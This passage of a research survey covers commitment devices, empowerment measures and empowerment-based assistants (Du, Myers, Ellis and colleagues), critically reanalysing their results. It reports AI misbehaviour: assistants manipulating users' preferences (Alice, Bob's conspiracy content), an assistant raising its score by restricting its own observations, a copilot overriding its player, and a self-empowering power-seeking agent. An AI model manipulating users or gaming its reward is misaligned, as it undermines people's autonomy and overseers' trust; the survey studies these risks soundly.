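where $u$ is how good an item is without temptation and $v$ is how tempting it is. Say keeping the money has $u = 3$ and $v = 0$, while spending it has $u = 1$ and $v = 1$. A menu with only "keep" is worth 3. With both options, the person still keeps the money, but the menu is worth only $3 - 1 = 2$, because resisting takes effort. If the temptation rises to $v = 4$, they give in and the menu is worth 1, the same as having to spend.

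The words "whatever I say" therefore matter. If the person can still persuade the assistant on Friday, spending remains on the menu and they may have to resist it all day. An assistant that reliably refuses spares them that effort. In this model the person's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime, so the smaller menu is unambiguously better for them and no later self loses out. The model assumes set betweenness: if menu $A$ is at least as good as menu $B$, then a menu combining them is no better than $A$ and no worse than $B$. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this may fail if temptations add up or occur at random.

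Removing an option is riskier when the person may learn something before choosing. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, combine both considerations. In a version with logarithmic values, the person divides 100 between an amount $c$ spent on Friday and an amount $k$ saved for later. Their two rankings are

$$\text{Sunday: } \theta \log c + \log k \qquad \text{Friday: } \theta \log c + \lambda \log k$$

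Here $\theta$ measures how much they need to spend. They learn it only on Friday, and no one else learns it. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is lower when the temptation to spend is stronger. Without temptation, the best arrangement is complete freedom. If $\theta$ were known in advance, the best arrangement would be a fixed amount of spending.

Between these extremes, Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings, and often consists of nothing else. For instance, if $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 and $\lambda = 0.8$, the assistant should let the person spend up to about 56 without asking why, and refuse anything above that. By Sunday's ranking, even the greatest possible need justifies spending only 60, so a request for more than 60 must partly reflect temptation. The best limit is below 60 because it also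 restrains people with smaller needs who would overspend. With stronger temptation ($\lambda = 0.6$), the limit falls to about 52.

A simple limit is the best arrangement only if the likelihood of a need doesn't fall too sharply as the need grows. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a need that is 1% greater can be at most about 6% less likely. Otherwise, the best arrangement may also forbid some amounts below the limit, or impose a penalty that benefits nobody. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (2013), Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the original results and showed that such penalties can be optimal in more cases than Amador and colleagues had thought. An assistant could similarly charge a fee to release the money on Friday, as banks do for early withdrawals.

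If the assistant can check the person's reasons, it can set a limit and allow exceptions. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, show that when checking is easy enough, the best rule gives the person freedom up to a threshold and lets them request a check if the threshold constrains them enough. If the check confirms their need, they can go above it. For the boiler, the assistant might ask to see the plumber's quote. This seems better than any of the four rules when evidence is easy to get, although it requires the person to justify themselves to their own assistant.

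Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to limits set by a paternalist, someone who cares about a person but disagrees with that person's preferences. The model can therefore help the assistant carry out a request for a limit, but it doesn't justify imposing one on somebody who never asked.

### Preferences the assistant can change

So far, the assistant has had no influence on how the person's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when it can influence them. In the opening example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good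 habits. Alice would then be satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

The dynamic reward MDP adds the person's changeable state of mind to an ordinary MDP. Each state of mind has its own reward function, which can rate any action, including those taken while the person is in a different state of mind. The assistant's actions can change the person's state of mind, so a designer has to choose which reward functions to use when evaluating those actions.

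In one example, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Before he changes, Bob rates seeing it at −100 and being left alone at 10. Afterwards he rates seeing it at 100. If the assistant scores each step by Bob's view at the time, three steps of conspiracy content total $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective. They also prove that, for a class of problems with two reward functions and a permanent change, if the changed person gives higher average ratings, then changing them is always optimal over a long enough planning horizon. Shortening the horizon prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others, such as clickbait that gets attention now and loses trust later.

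Scoring everything by the person's initial view can lock that view in, even if they would have had good reasons to change it. Nor does this scoring always prevent the assistant from influencing them. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life, and an assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into it anyway. Scoring by his final view would give the assistant even more freedom to shape that view.

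Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their most cautious proposal allows only policies that score at least as high as doing nothing under every possible reward function. In the Friday case, doing nothing leaves the money available. Refusing the money scores lower under the person's Friday preferences, so an assistant following this proposal would never hold the person to their earlier request.

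Carroll and colleagues think that a change in someone's beliefs about the world generally shouldn't count as a change in their reward function, but current methods of learning rewards don't reliably separate the two. If someone wants to spend money, whether because their boiler broke or because they crave shopping, these methods can mistake either for a new preference for spending.

They also argue that the right answer may depend on facts outside the model. When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Her case has the same states, transitions and numbers as Bob's, though many people would approve of the nudges but not the conspiracy content. No objective that uses only those numbers can treat the two cases differently.

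One missing fact is whether the person asked for the influence. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly express a preference about which of one's later preferences should count, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this. Diana's advance request for nudges would then distinguish her from Bob, who never asked for conspiracy content. But once Bob has changed, he wants the assistant to keep showing him that content even if he later stops believing it. He could then make the same kind of request as the person on Sunday, and an assistant that honoured it would make its influence on him permanent.

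## Measuring how much a person's actions can change

An assistant that only protects or enlarges a person's options doesn't have to settle which of the person's changing preferences to serve. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. A robot that tries to guess the goal wrongly chooses B. A robot that considers only the person's options opens B and C, so the person can reach C even though the robot never identified it as the goal. Opening A or D would add no options, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

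One reason to expect this to work is that very different goals often require the same things, such as money or freedom to move. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues. Roughly, if one action leads to every kind of future that another does, and to others as well, it is better under most reward functions. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that it may be worse for any particular goal.

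### Doors, rooms and bits

The usual measure of options in this work comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*. They wanted a single quantity that would explain why sugar is good for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money in the bank for a person. Counting the available actions wouldn't do, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results. So they treated the world as a communication channel. The person sends a message by acting, and the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest mutual information that any mix of actions could produce:

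$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ is an action or a fixed sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state afterwards. In the original version, $S'$ is instead what the agent senses afterwards, so effects it can never perceive don't count.

Suppose a person must go through one of four doors, each leading to a different room. Choosing the doors equally often gives 2 bits of mutual information between door and room, the maximum possible, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits.

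Adding a fifth door that leads to the same room as the fourth still leaves four possible results, so empowerment stays at 2 bits. Using all five doors equally often would give only 1.92 bits, because the person would end up in the shared room 40% of the time. Using each of the two duplicate doors half as often as each of the others gives the full 2 bits.

Replacing the doors with a button that sends the person to one of the four rooms at random reduces empowerment to 0 bits, and adding more such buttons leaves it at 0. Unreliable doors give values in between. If each of two doors leads to its own room 90% of the time and to the other room otherwise, empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for two reliable doors.

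When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in their introduction, *Empowerment*. For example, a person on a floor of square tiles can step in four directions or stand still on each turn. Two turns allow 25 sequences of actions, which lead to 13 different tiles in the open, so the person's empowerment is 3.7 bits. At the end of a corridor one tile wide, the same 25 sequences lead to only three tiles, and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits.

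The result depends on how far ahead one looks. In the finances case, suppose that by next year a person could spend the savings in an open account on a car, a long trip or a deposit on a flat, or leave the money there. Those four possible outcomes amount to 2 bits, and locking the account reduces this to 0. Measured over ten years, the locked account might score higher because it leaves the person with more to spend.

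The measure also depends on what counts as a different state. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left hand or the right leads to the same state if the state includes only the page, but to different states if it also includes the hands. A designer has to decide what the state includes for every assistant.

### How economists rank menus

Economists have studied the same question for menus of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked which of two menus gives a person more freedom, and proposed three axioms. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, calls them indifference between no-choice situations, strict monotonicity and independence:

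- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more.

The only ranking that satisfies all three is by the number of options. For example, the two-option menus {flat, car} and {boat, trip} must tie. A flat alone ties with a boat alone, so after adding a car to both, {flat, car} ties with {boat, car}. A car alone ties with a trip alone, so after adding a boat to both, {boat, car} ties with {boat, trip}. Since both original menus tie with {boat, car}, they tie with each other.

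If every option reliably leads to a different state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options, so it ranks menus the same way as counting the options does. The two measures differ when a menu gains a fifth door that doesn't lead anywhere new, which raises the count but not the empowerment.

These measures also share the weakness that adding a terrible option raises them. Potoms and Lauwers discuss adding the option of being beheaded at dawn to a menu of twelve equally good options. They quote Pattanaik and Xu as later accepting that this would not normally increase anyone's freedom, which contradicts strict monotonicity. Empowerment also rises with the added option, from 3.58 to 3.70 bits.

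Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started from what people prefer instead of how free they are. He considered someone who likes every menu at least as much as any part of it. He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu makes no difference to this person, adding them to a larger menu that contains it makes no difference either. He proved that such a person chooses between menus as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a menu $M$ is

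$$V(M) = \sum_{k} p(k) \max_{x \in M} u_k(x)$$

where $p(k)$ is the weight on taste $k$ and $u_k(x)$ is the value of option $x$ under that taste. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that liking larger menus is not enough by itself to support this reading. Without Kreps's other assumption, it supports only a model of someone who is extremely pessimistic about their future tastes.

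For example, say a person is 60% likely to want a home, which makes a flat worth 10 and a pension 4, and 40% likely to want security, which makes the flat worth 2 and the pension 8. A menu with only the flat is worth 6.8, one with only the pension is worth 5.6, and one with both is worth 9.2. Adding a boat that is never the best choice under either taste adds nothing, and the same is true of a terrible option such as execution. When the human never errs, the value of waiting in the off-switch game is calculated the same way, with "go ahead" and "stop" on the menu.

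Kreps's formula therefore handles bad options better than counting does, but it requires a list of possible tastes and their probabilities, which Du and colleagues wanted to avoid. An assistant can't fully infer these from the menus people choose. As Sadowski (2013) notes in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, standard models of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs about them. Doubling every value under the taste for a home and halving the weight on that taste leaves all comparisons between menus the same, so an assistant could not tell whether the person is likely to want a flat or would want one very much. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, got stronger uniqueness results by letting people choose among a richer set of menus. Their model also allows for people who sometimes prefer smaller menus.

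Ranking menus by size is a special case of Kreps's formula. Suppose a person is equally likely to want each of $N$ outcomes, and gets 1 if the menu includes the one they want and 0 otherwise. The value of a menu is then its size divided by $N$. So an assistant that counts options acts as if every outcome were equally likely to be the one the person wants.

### Measuring what people actually do

To compute empowerment, the assistant has to know which actions the person could take and what each would lead to, including actions they have never tried. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn from watching alone, so they proposed three simpler measures of another agent's choice. Discrete choice is the number of states the agent might reach within $n$ steps, given how it behaves. Entropic choice is the entropy of the state it will be in after $n$ steps. Immediate choice is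 the entropy of its next action.

Entropic choice can be split into two parts:

$$H(S') = I(A;S') + H(S' \mid A)$$

The first part is the person's influence and the second is noise. In a world without noise, entropic choice equals the mutual information for the person's own behaviour. Entropic choice also counts noise, so the random button scores 2 bits, the same as four working doors. But Franzmeyer and colleagues condition the measure on the assistant's actions, so the assistant can't raise it by moving the person around at random.

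Counting reachable states has a similar problem. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, observe that a state can remain reachable while other people or outside forces determine whether it occurs. If an assistant picks the room, all four rooms may still be reachable, but the person has no say in which one they enter.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, keep the mutual information but drop the maximum. Their effective empowerment uses the policies that the human and the assistant really follow, $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$:

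$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, I(A^H_t; S^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

$S^+$ is the state at a random later time, about ten steps ahead on average when $\gamma = 0.9$. The sum gives the assistant a reason to put the person in positions where they will have influence later. This version is easier to estimate because the assistant needs only samples of ordinary behaviour.

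Myers and colleagues also describe this measure geometrically. With three possible future states, any set of probabilities for them is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each action the person could take gives one point, and together the points span a polygon. Averaging the points by how often the person takes each action gives a point inside the polygon. If an obstacle makes every action lead to the same outcome, the points coincide, and an assistant that removes the obstacle spreads them apart.

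The mutual information is the average distance from the centre to the actions' points, weighted by how often the person takes each action. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the average predicts what an action leads to. Myers and colleagues equate the mutual information with the distance to the furthest point, but the two are equal only when the person takes each action with the frequency that maximises the mutual information. Someone who uses the first of four doors 97% of the time and the others 1% each has an effective empowerment of 0.24 bits for that choice, although the furthest points are 6.64 bits from the centre.

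An option that the person never uses has no weight at all. The following comparison takes a single choice of room:

| Situation | Possible rooms | Entropic choice | Effective empowerment | Maximum empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors, used equally often | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Four doors, the fourth never used | 4 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |
| The assistant locks the fourth door | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
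| Four doors, only the first ever used | 4 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| A button that picks a room at random | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Locking a door that a person never uses doesn't change their effective empowerment. If the person with the savings has never made a withdrawal, and the assistant expects this to continue, moving the money into the five-year account doesn't change it either, though it does lower their maximum empowerment. Which measure is better here depends on why the option goes unused. Ignoring unused options means the assistant doesn't have to protect thousands of trivial ones, but it also leaves out options such as fire exits, which go unused until there is an emergency.

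Yang and colleagues, who also use effective empowerment, say that a person locked in a room has more of it with a key than without one, even if they don't choose to leave. This example fits the maximum better than it fits their own formula, under which a key the person would never use adds nothing.

The two measures can also disagree when no options are neglected. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, simulated 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five outcomes. The maximum averaged 0.585 bits. People who were equally likely to want each outcome, and who always took the best action for the one they wanted, realised 0.497 bits on average. The situations were in groups of 50, and the two measures had the same top-ranked situation in only 58% of the groups.

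*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If someone doesn't know they can cancel a handover, that option adds to their objective empowerment but not to their subjective empowerment.

### From influence to reward

None of these quantities mentions how well the person does. Myers and colleagues prove a link, which they believe is the first of its kind. Let $J$ be the reward that a noisily rational human gets, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the goals they might have. Then, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

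$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)}$$

where $e \approx 2.718$ and information is in natural units of 1.44 bits. With $\beta = 1$ and an effective empowerment of 0.05 units, the average reward is at least 0.61.

The proof has two steps. First, the effect of any single action fades over a long enough horizon, so today's action is informative about the distant future only because both depend on the person's goal. Actions therefore carry no more information about the future than about the goal. Second, in the noisily rational model, people act differently for different goals only if their options differ noticeably in value, which requires some options to be worth a lot. If $\beta$ is higher, smaller differences in value are enough, so the guarantee weakens. With $\beta = 5$, the same 0.05 units guarantee only 0.12.

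The theorem assumes that goals are spread uniformly over states, as if a fixed amount of value were divided among all the states at random, with every division equally likely. The person is then as likely to care about being stuck in a cupboard as about being at home. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can work for other distributions, but it generally needs a correction that favours commonly wanted states. The designer has to know something about what people want to make that correction.

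It also assumes that every state can be reached. The proof uses a stronger version, in which a person's position in the distant future doesn't depend on where they are now. That excludes most decisions where people worry about losing options, such as spending their savings or selling a house they can't buy back.

The long horizon is necessary because, over a short one, people can have influence that does nothing for their goals. Someone with $\beta = 0$ picks among the four doors at random. Over a single step, their effective empowerment is 2 bits, but the inequality would limit it to zero. The inequality holds only once the effect of the random choice has faded. The theorem doesn't specify how large $\gamma$ must be. If the horizon is much longer than five years, locking up the savings is a brief delay, though that delay may be all that matters to someone who wants a flat next spring.

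Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average reward across goals. With an average of 0.61, the reward could still be zero for 39% of goals. Suppose there are ten rooms, and each is equally likely to be the only one the person wants. An assistant that opens the first nine doors gets an average reward of 0.9, and one that opens only the tenth gets 0.1, but only the second helps a person who wants the tenth room.

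Watching this person doesn't help an assistant that maximises effective empowerment. If all ten doors are open, the person goes to the tenth room every time, so their actions never vary and their effective empowerment is 0. If the assistant shuts the tenth door and the person wanders evenly among the other nine rooms, their effective empowerment rises to 3.17 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the general point that maximising this kind of influence requires randomness, which people avoid when they pursue a goal well.

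Myers and colleagues say this conflict is perhaps the main risk of their approach, and give the example of a family deciding to have a child. Having a child will leave the family with far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant should not hinder them.

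## Assistants trained to increase human control

An assistant that maximises people's options can get in the way of what they want, but one that tries to work out their goal can guess wrong. Du and colleagues compared the two in 2020. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment, trains an assistant by reinforcement learning on the reward

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

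where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human. The first term covers anything unrelated to the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The second is the human's empowerment, with a weight $c$ that the designer chooses.

### Freeing a trapped human

In the first test, a simulated human on a grid headed for a goal square but couldn't move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move a block to any free neighbouring square. It saw the human and the blocks, but not the goal. To estimate empowerment, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different end states.

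Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference from a list of candidate goals. These are the results over 100 random goals when the human started in the centre with a block on every side:

| Assistant | Human reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers the goal from a short list that includes it | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from a short list that omits it | 55% | 3.3 |
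| Infers the goal, with every square on the list | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The step counts leave out failed trials, so they flatter the assistants that failed often.

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The human then waited on a neighbouring square, which gave the assistant no new evidence to change its beliefs. It left the block there until the trial timed out after 1,000 steps. An assistant maximising empowerment would have moved the block, because the block limited where the human could go. For this reason, Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

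The simulated human was unusually passive. A real person might point at the block or try to push it, and the human in a full assistance game would have a reason to give some signal like this. But if the true goal isn't on the list, no signal can lead the assistant to it.

Empowerment took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference from a correct short list of possible goals, and Du and colleagues accept that inference is better when such a list is available. Empowerment's advantage was also smaller when the human started in a corner, where even the worst version of goal inference succeeded 90% of the time.

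### Sharing the controls of a lander

Du and colleagues then tested the method with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's inputs. It received the lander's position and speed and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. Both versions of the copilot received a reward for successful landings, and one also received an empowerment bonus.

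Calculating empowerment properly would have taken too long during a game, so the program simulated ten random flights from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions as a substitute. Like entropic choice, this measure can be high because of noise rather than control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes equal noise in every state.

Each participant played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the empowerment bonus (p < 0.0001). The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the lander, although nobody had programmed it to do so. In simulations, the bonus raised the success rate from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot who pressed a wrong control 30% of the time, but made no real difference for a pilot who kept repeating earlier inputs.

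It's less clear that players had more control. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions. Their comments suggest that the lander flew more steadily but that they had less control over its left and right thrusters. This isn't surprising, since the random flights measure how controllable the lander is, no matter who controls it. When Du and colleagues set the weight $c$ too high, the copilot overrode the player and made the lander hover.

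### Estimating influence from examples

Simulating random actions works badly in larger environments. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues replaced it with a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations, which learns from recorded behaviour. (A successor representation is a summary of which states tend to follow the present one.)

The method uses contrastive learning. It pairs each of many moments from past play with a state that came a random number of steps later. A neural network learns to distinguish each moment's true future from those of other moments. After training, the network's score for a pair is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more likely that future is after that moment than in general.

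Myers and colleagues train two such scores. One describes the moment by the state and both players' actions, and the other leaves out the human's action. Subtracting the second from the first gives, again up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$$

which is how much the human's action changed the probability of the future that followed. Its average is the mutual information in their definition of effective empowerment, so the assistant can use it as a reward.

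For example, if a person uses four doors equally often, choosing the first door raises the probability of reaching the first room from 1/4 to 1, so the assistant's reward is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

The assistant also has to plan ahead, because clearing an obstacle may increase the person's influence only several steps later. A version that optimized only the immediate reward did far worse.

On the grid with two blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as the 2020 one, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve dishes together. The average scores in three kitchens were:

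| Kitchen | Successor representations | Reward inference | 2020 method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

These scores are weak evidence against reward inference in general, because the version tested here did no better than a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third. Reward inference can do better, as it later did in Minecraft with AssistanceZero. The random assistant is probably a more useful comparison, and the new method beat it by 21% to 40%.

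In one example from Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. An assistant trained only to finish a dish quickly might have filled the second pot.

The experiments used a model trained to imitate human play in place of real people. The assistant learned by trial and error alongside this model, which real people might not tolerate for long. The method also requires the assistant to see what the human does. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score that way without helping anyone. The method accounts for only one human, and Yang and colleagues later found that such assistants can reduce a bystander's control.

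### Writing code up to the next decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Programmers often accept a long suggestion, then have to repair the part where the assistant guessed wrong. To avoid this, the paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop before the programmer's next real choice.

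It needs only finished programs. The method cuts each one at a random point and asks a language model how likely the text after the cut is, given the text before it. It then selects the longest continuation of $i$ tokens (short pieces of text) that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program up to the cut and $\hat\pi$ is the model's probability for the whole continuation. In other words, that probability must be above $2^{-\eta}$. The assistant learns to produce the selected text and then stop.

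For example, suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95% and 90%, and the fifth has 40%. The first four together have a probability of 83%, which falls to 33% with the fifth. With $\eta = 0.32$ the cutoff is 80%, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. The cutoff also limits length, because even if every token has a probability of 99%, their combined probability falls below 80% at the 23rd token.

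The connection with empowerment is an upper bound. The next token can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about the token itself:

$$I(\ell_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

Here $\ell^+$ is the future text. Typing a nearly certain token gives the programmer almost no influence, so the assistant may as well type it. Ellis and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from the probability of the one token the programmer wrote, which they call a rough approximation. Unlike the earlier methods, Empower never calculates how much influence the programmer would have afterwards. It assumes that reaching the next unpredictable point is enough.

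### Simulated programmers

In the simulations, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion, then add up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the same assistant to write the next 20 tokens of a program wherever they happened to end. The table gives the share of problems solved:

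| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuning | Untrained | Gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% | 191% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 151% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 107% |
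| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 93% |

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis and colleagues report an average gain of 192%, but the average across these six pairings is about 107%, and only the best pairing comes close to 192%. The abstract of the paper's 2026 version for ICML, a machine learning conference, no longer includes the 192% figure.

Fine-tuning is also a weak baseline, because it did worse than no training in four of the six pairings. With the Llama programmer, an untrained Qwen3-8B with suggestions capped at ten tokens solved 19.8% of problems, compared with 21.8% for Empower, a gap that chance could explain. Still, Empower solved the most problems in every pairing. It also did best on a score that penalises correct programs for the text the programmer had to read and write.

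Language models wrote the training programs and simulated the programmers, so these results may not carry over to people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of simulator matters. In its comparisons with real users, an assistant trained with a learned model of users won 57% of the time against one trained with a different simulator.

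### The study with real programmers

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks around a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in a random order hidden from the researcher. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

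Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more than the other assistant (p = 0.015). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. 61% of participants found its suggestions more relevant, but a majority that small could easily be chance.

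Participants preferred the less intrusive Empower assistant, but this doesn't establish that it stopped in the right places. Its suggestions averaged 44 characters, compared with 82 for the untrained assistant, and people may simply like shorter and rarer suggestions. Participants deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion from the Empower assistant, 9.6 compared with 12.9. But if the accepted suggestions were of average length, they deleted a larger share of its text, 22% compared with 16%. Ellis and colleagues also posted recordings of sessions and say these show the untrained assistant often making wrong assumptions about what the user intended.

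A fairer test would compare Empower with an assistant whose suggestions were just as short and rare but ended at arbitrary points. In a similar comparison in the simulations, Empower beat assistants trained to write ten tokens or a random number of tokens.

The study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations, $\eta = 4$ instead of 0.32, because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. This lowers the cutoff from 80% to about 6%. A training example could then continue through three fifty-fifty choices in a row, because their combined probability of 12.5% is above the cutoff, so the assistant that people liked had learned to make some real choices for them.

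### Predictable is not the same as unimportant

Suppose a programmer is writing a shop's refund code, which has to check whether a customer can still get a refund. In 95% of such programs, a purchase made exactly 30 days ago qualifies, and in 5% it doesn't. The programmer also has to name a variable, and two names are equally likely. The comparison that sets the refund deadline has 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and the name has 1 bit. With a probability cutoff of 80%, the assistant learns to fill in the comparison and leave the name to the programmer, although only the comparison affects who gets a refund.

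The training data doesn't correct this. When a program contains the rare comparison, the training example ends just before it because the comparison has a low probability. So the assistant learns to write the common version or to stop, but never to write the rare one.

The threshold leaves out the size of the possible loss. Suppose the assistant saves the programmer one unit of effort by writing the comparison, but is wrong 5% of the time without the programmer noticing. Writing it is worthwhile only if the loss from a mistake is less than 20 units. Empower makes the same choice whether that loss is 2 units or 2,000, whereas an assistant in the off-switch game would take the size of the loss into account.

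In a code editor, the programmer can see each suggestion and reject it, although a typical-looking line is probably easy to approve without reading. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that carry out predictable actions automatically, which would remove this check. In the finances case, the agent would sensibly pay the rent and leave the savings alone, but it might also accept the bank's new terms and conditions because people nearly always click "accept".

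How predictable a program is also depends on the model that estimates the probabilities. Ellis and colleagues deliberately didn't show this model the programming problem. Showing it the problem, or using a better model, would have made more of each program predictable, and the assistant would have learned to write more of it. If the model could predict everything a programmer was going to write, the programmer would have nothing left to do, but the method would measure no loss of empowerment, because fully predictable actions carry no information.

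### Work since Empower

No independent replication of Empower seems to have appeared by December 2026. The largest follow-up, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), comes from an overlapping group and trains an agent to increase its own empowerment instead of a human's. One part of the agent learns as many distinguishable skills as it can, and another seeks out states where more of those skills are available. In Crafter, a survival game, the agent learned to make tools and to build a house at night when enemies appeared. Ellis and colleagues had warned that training an assistant to empower itself would produce a general power-seeking agent.

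Ji and colleagues also had to decide which variables should count toward the agent's control, because an agent can get a high score by controlling meaningless ones. In Crafter they counted only the agent's control over its inventory. Including its health would have rewarded the agent for being able to lower its health as well as raise it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that counting control over meaningless variables can make an assistant useless. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can either let them reach any of the goals, or block all four and let them flip seven switches that don't affect any goal. The person's maximum empowerment is 3.7 bits in the first case and 9 bits in the second, so an assistant that maximises empowerment will block the goals and offer the switches.

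They apply this criticism to both the 2020 and the 2024 methods, but it seems stronger against the 2020 one, because the 2024 measure, effective empowerment, counts only what people actually do. Someone intent only on reaching a goal would leave the switches alone, so the switches would contribute 0 bits, while being able to reach all four goals would contribute 2 bits if each were equally likely. An assistant using effective empowerment would make the right choice here, unless the person flipped switches out of boredom.

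*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) avoids the problem differently, by measuring which of many possible goals a person could attain.

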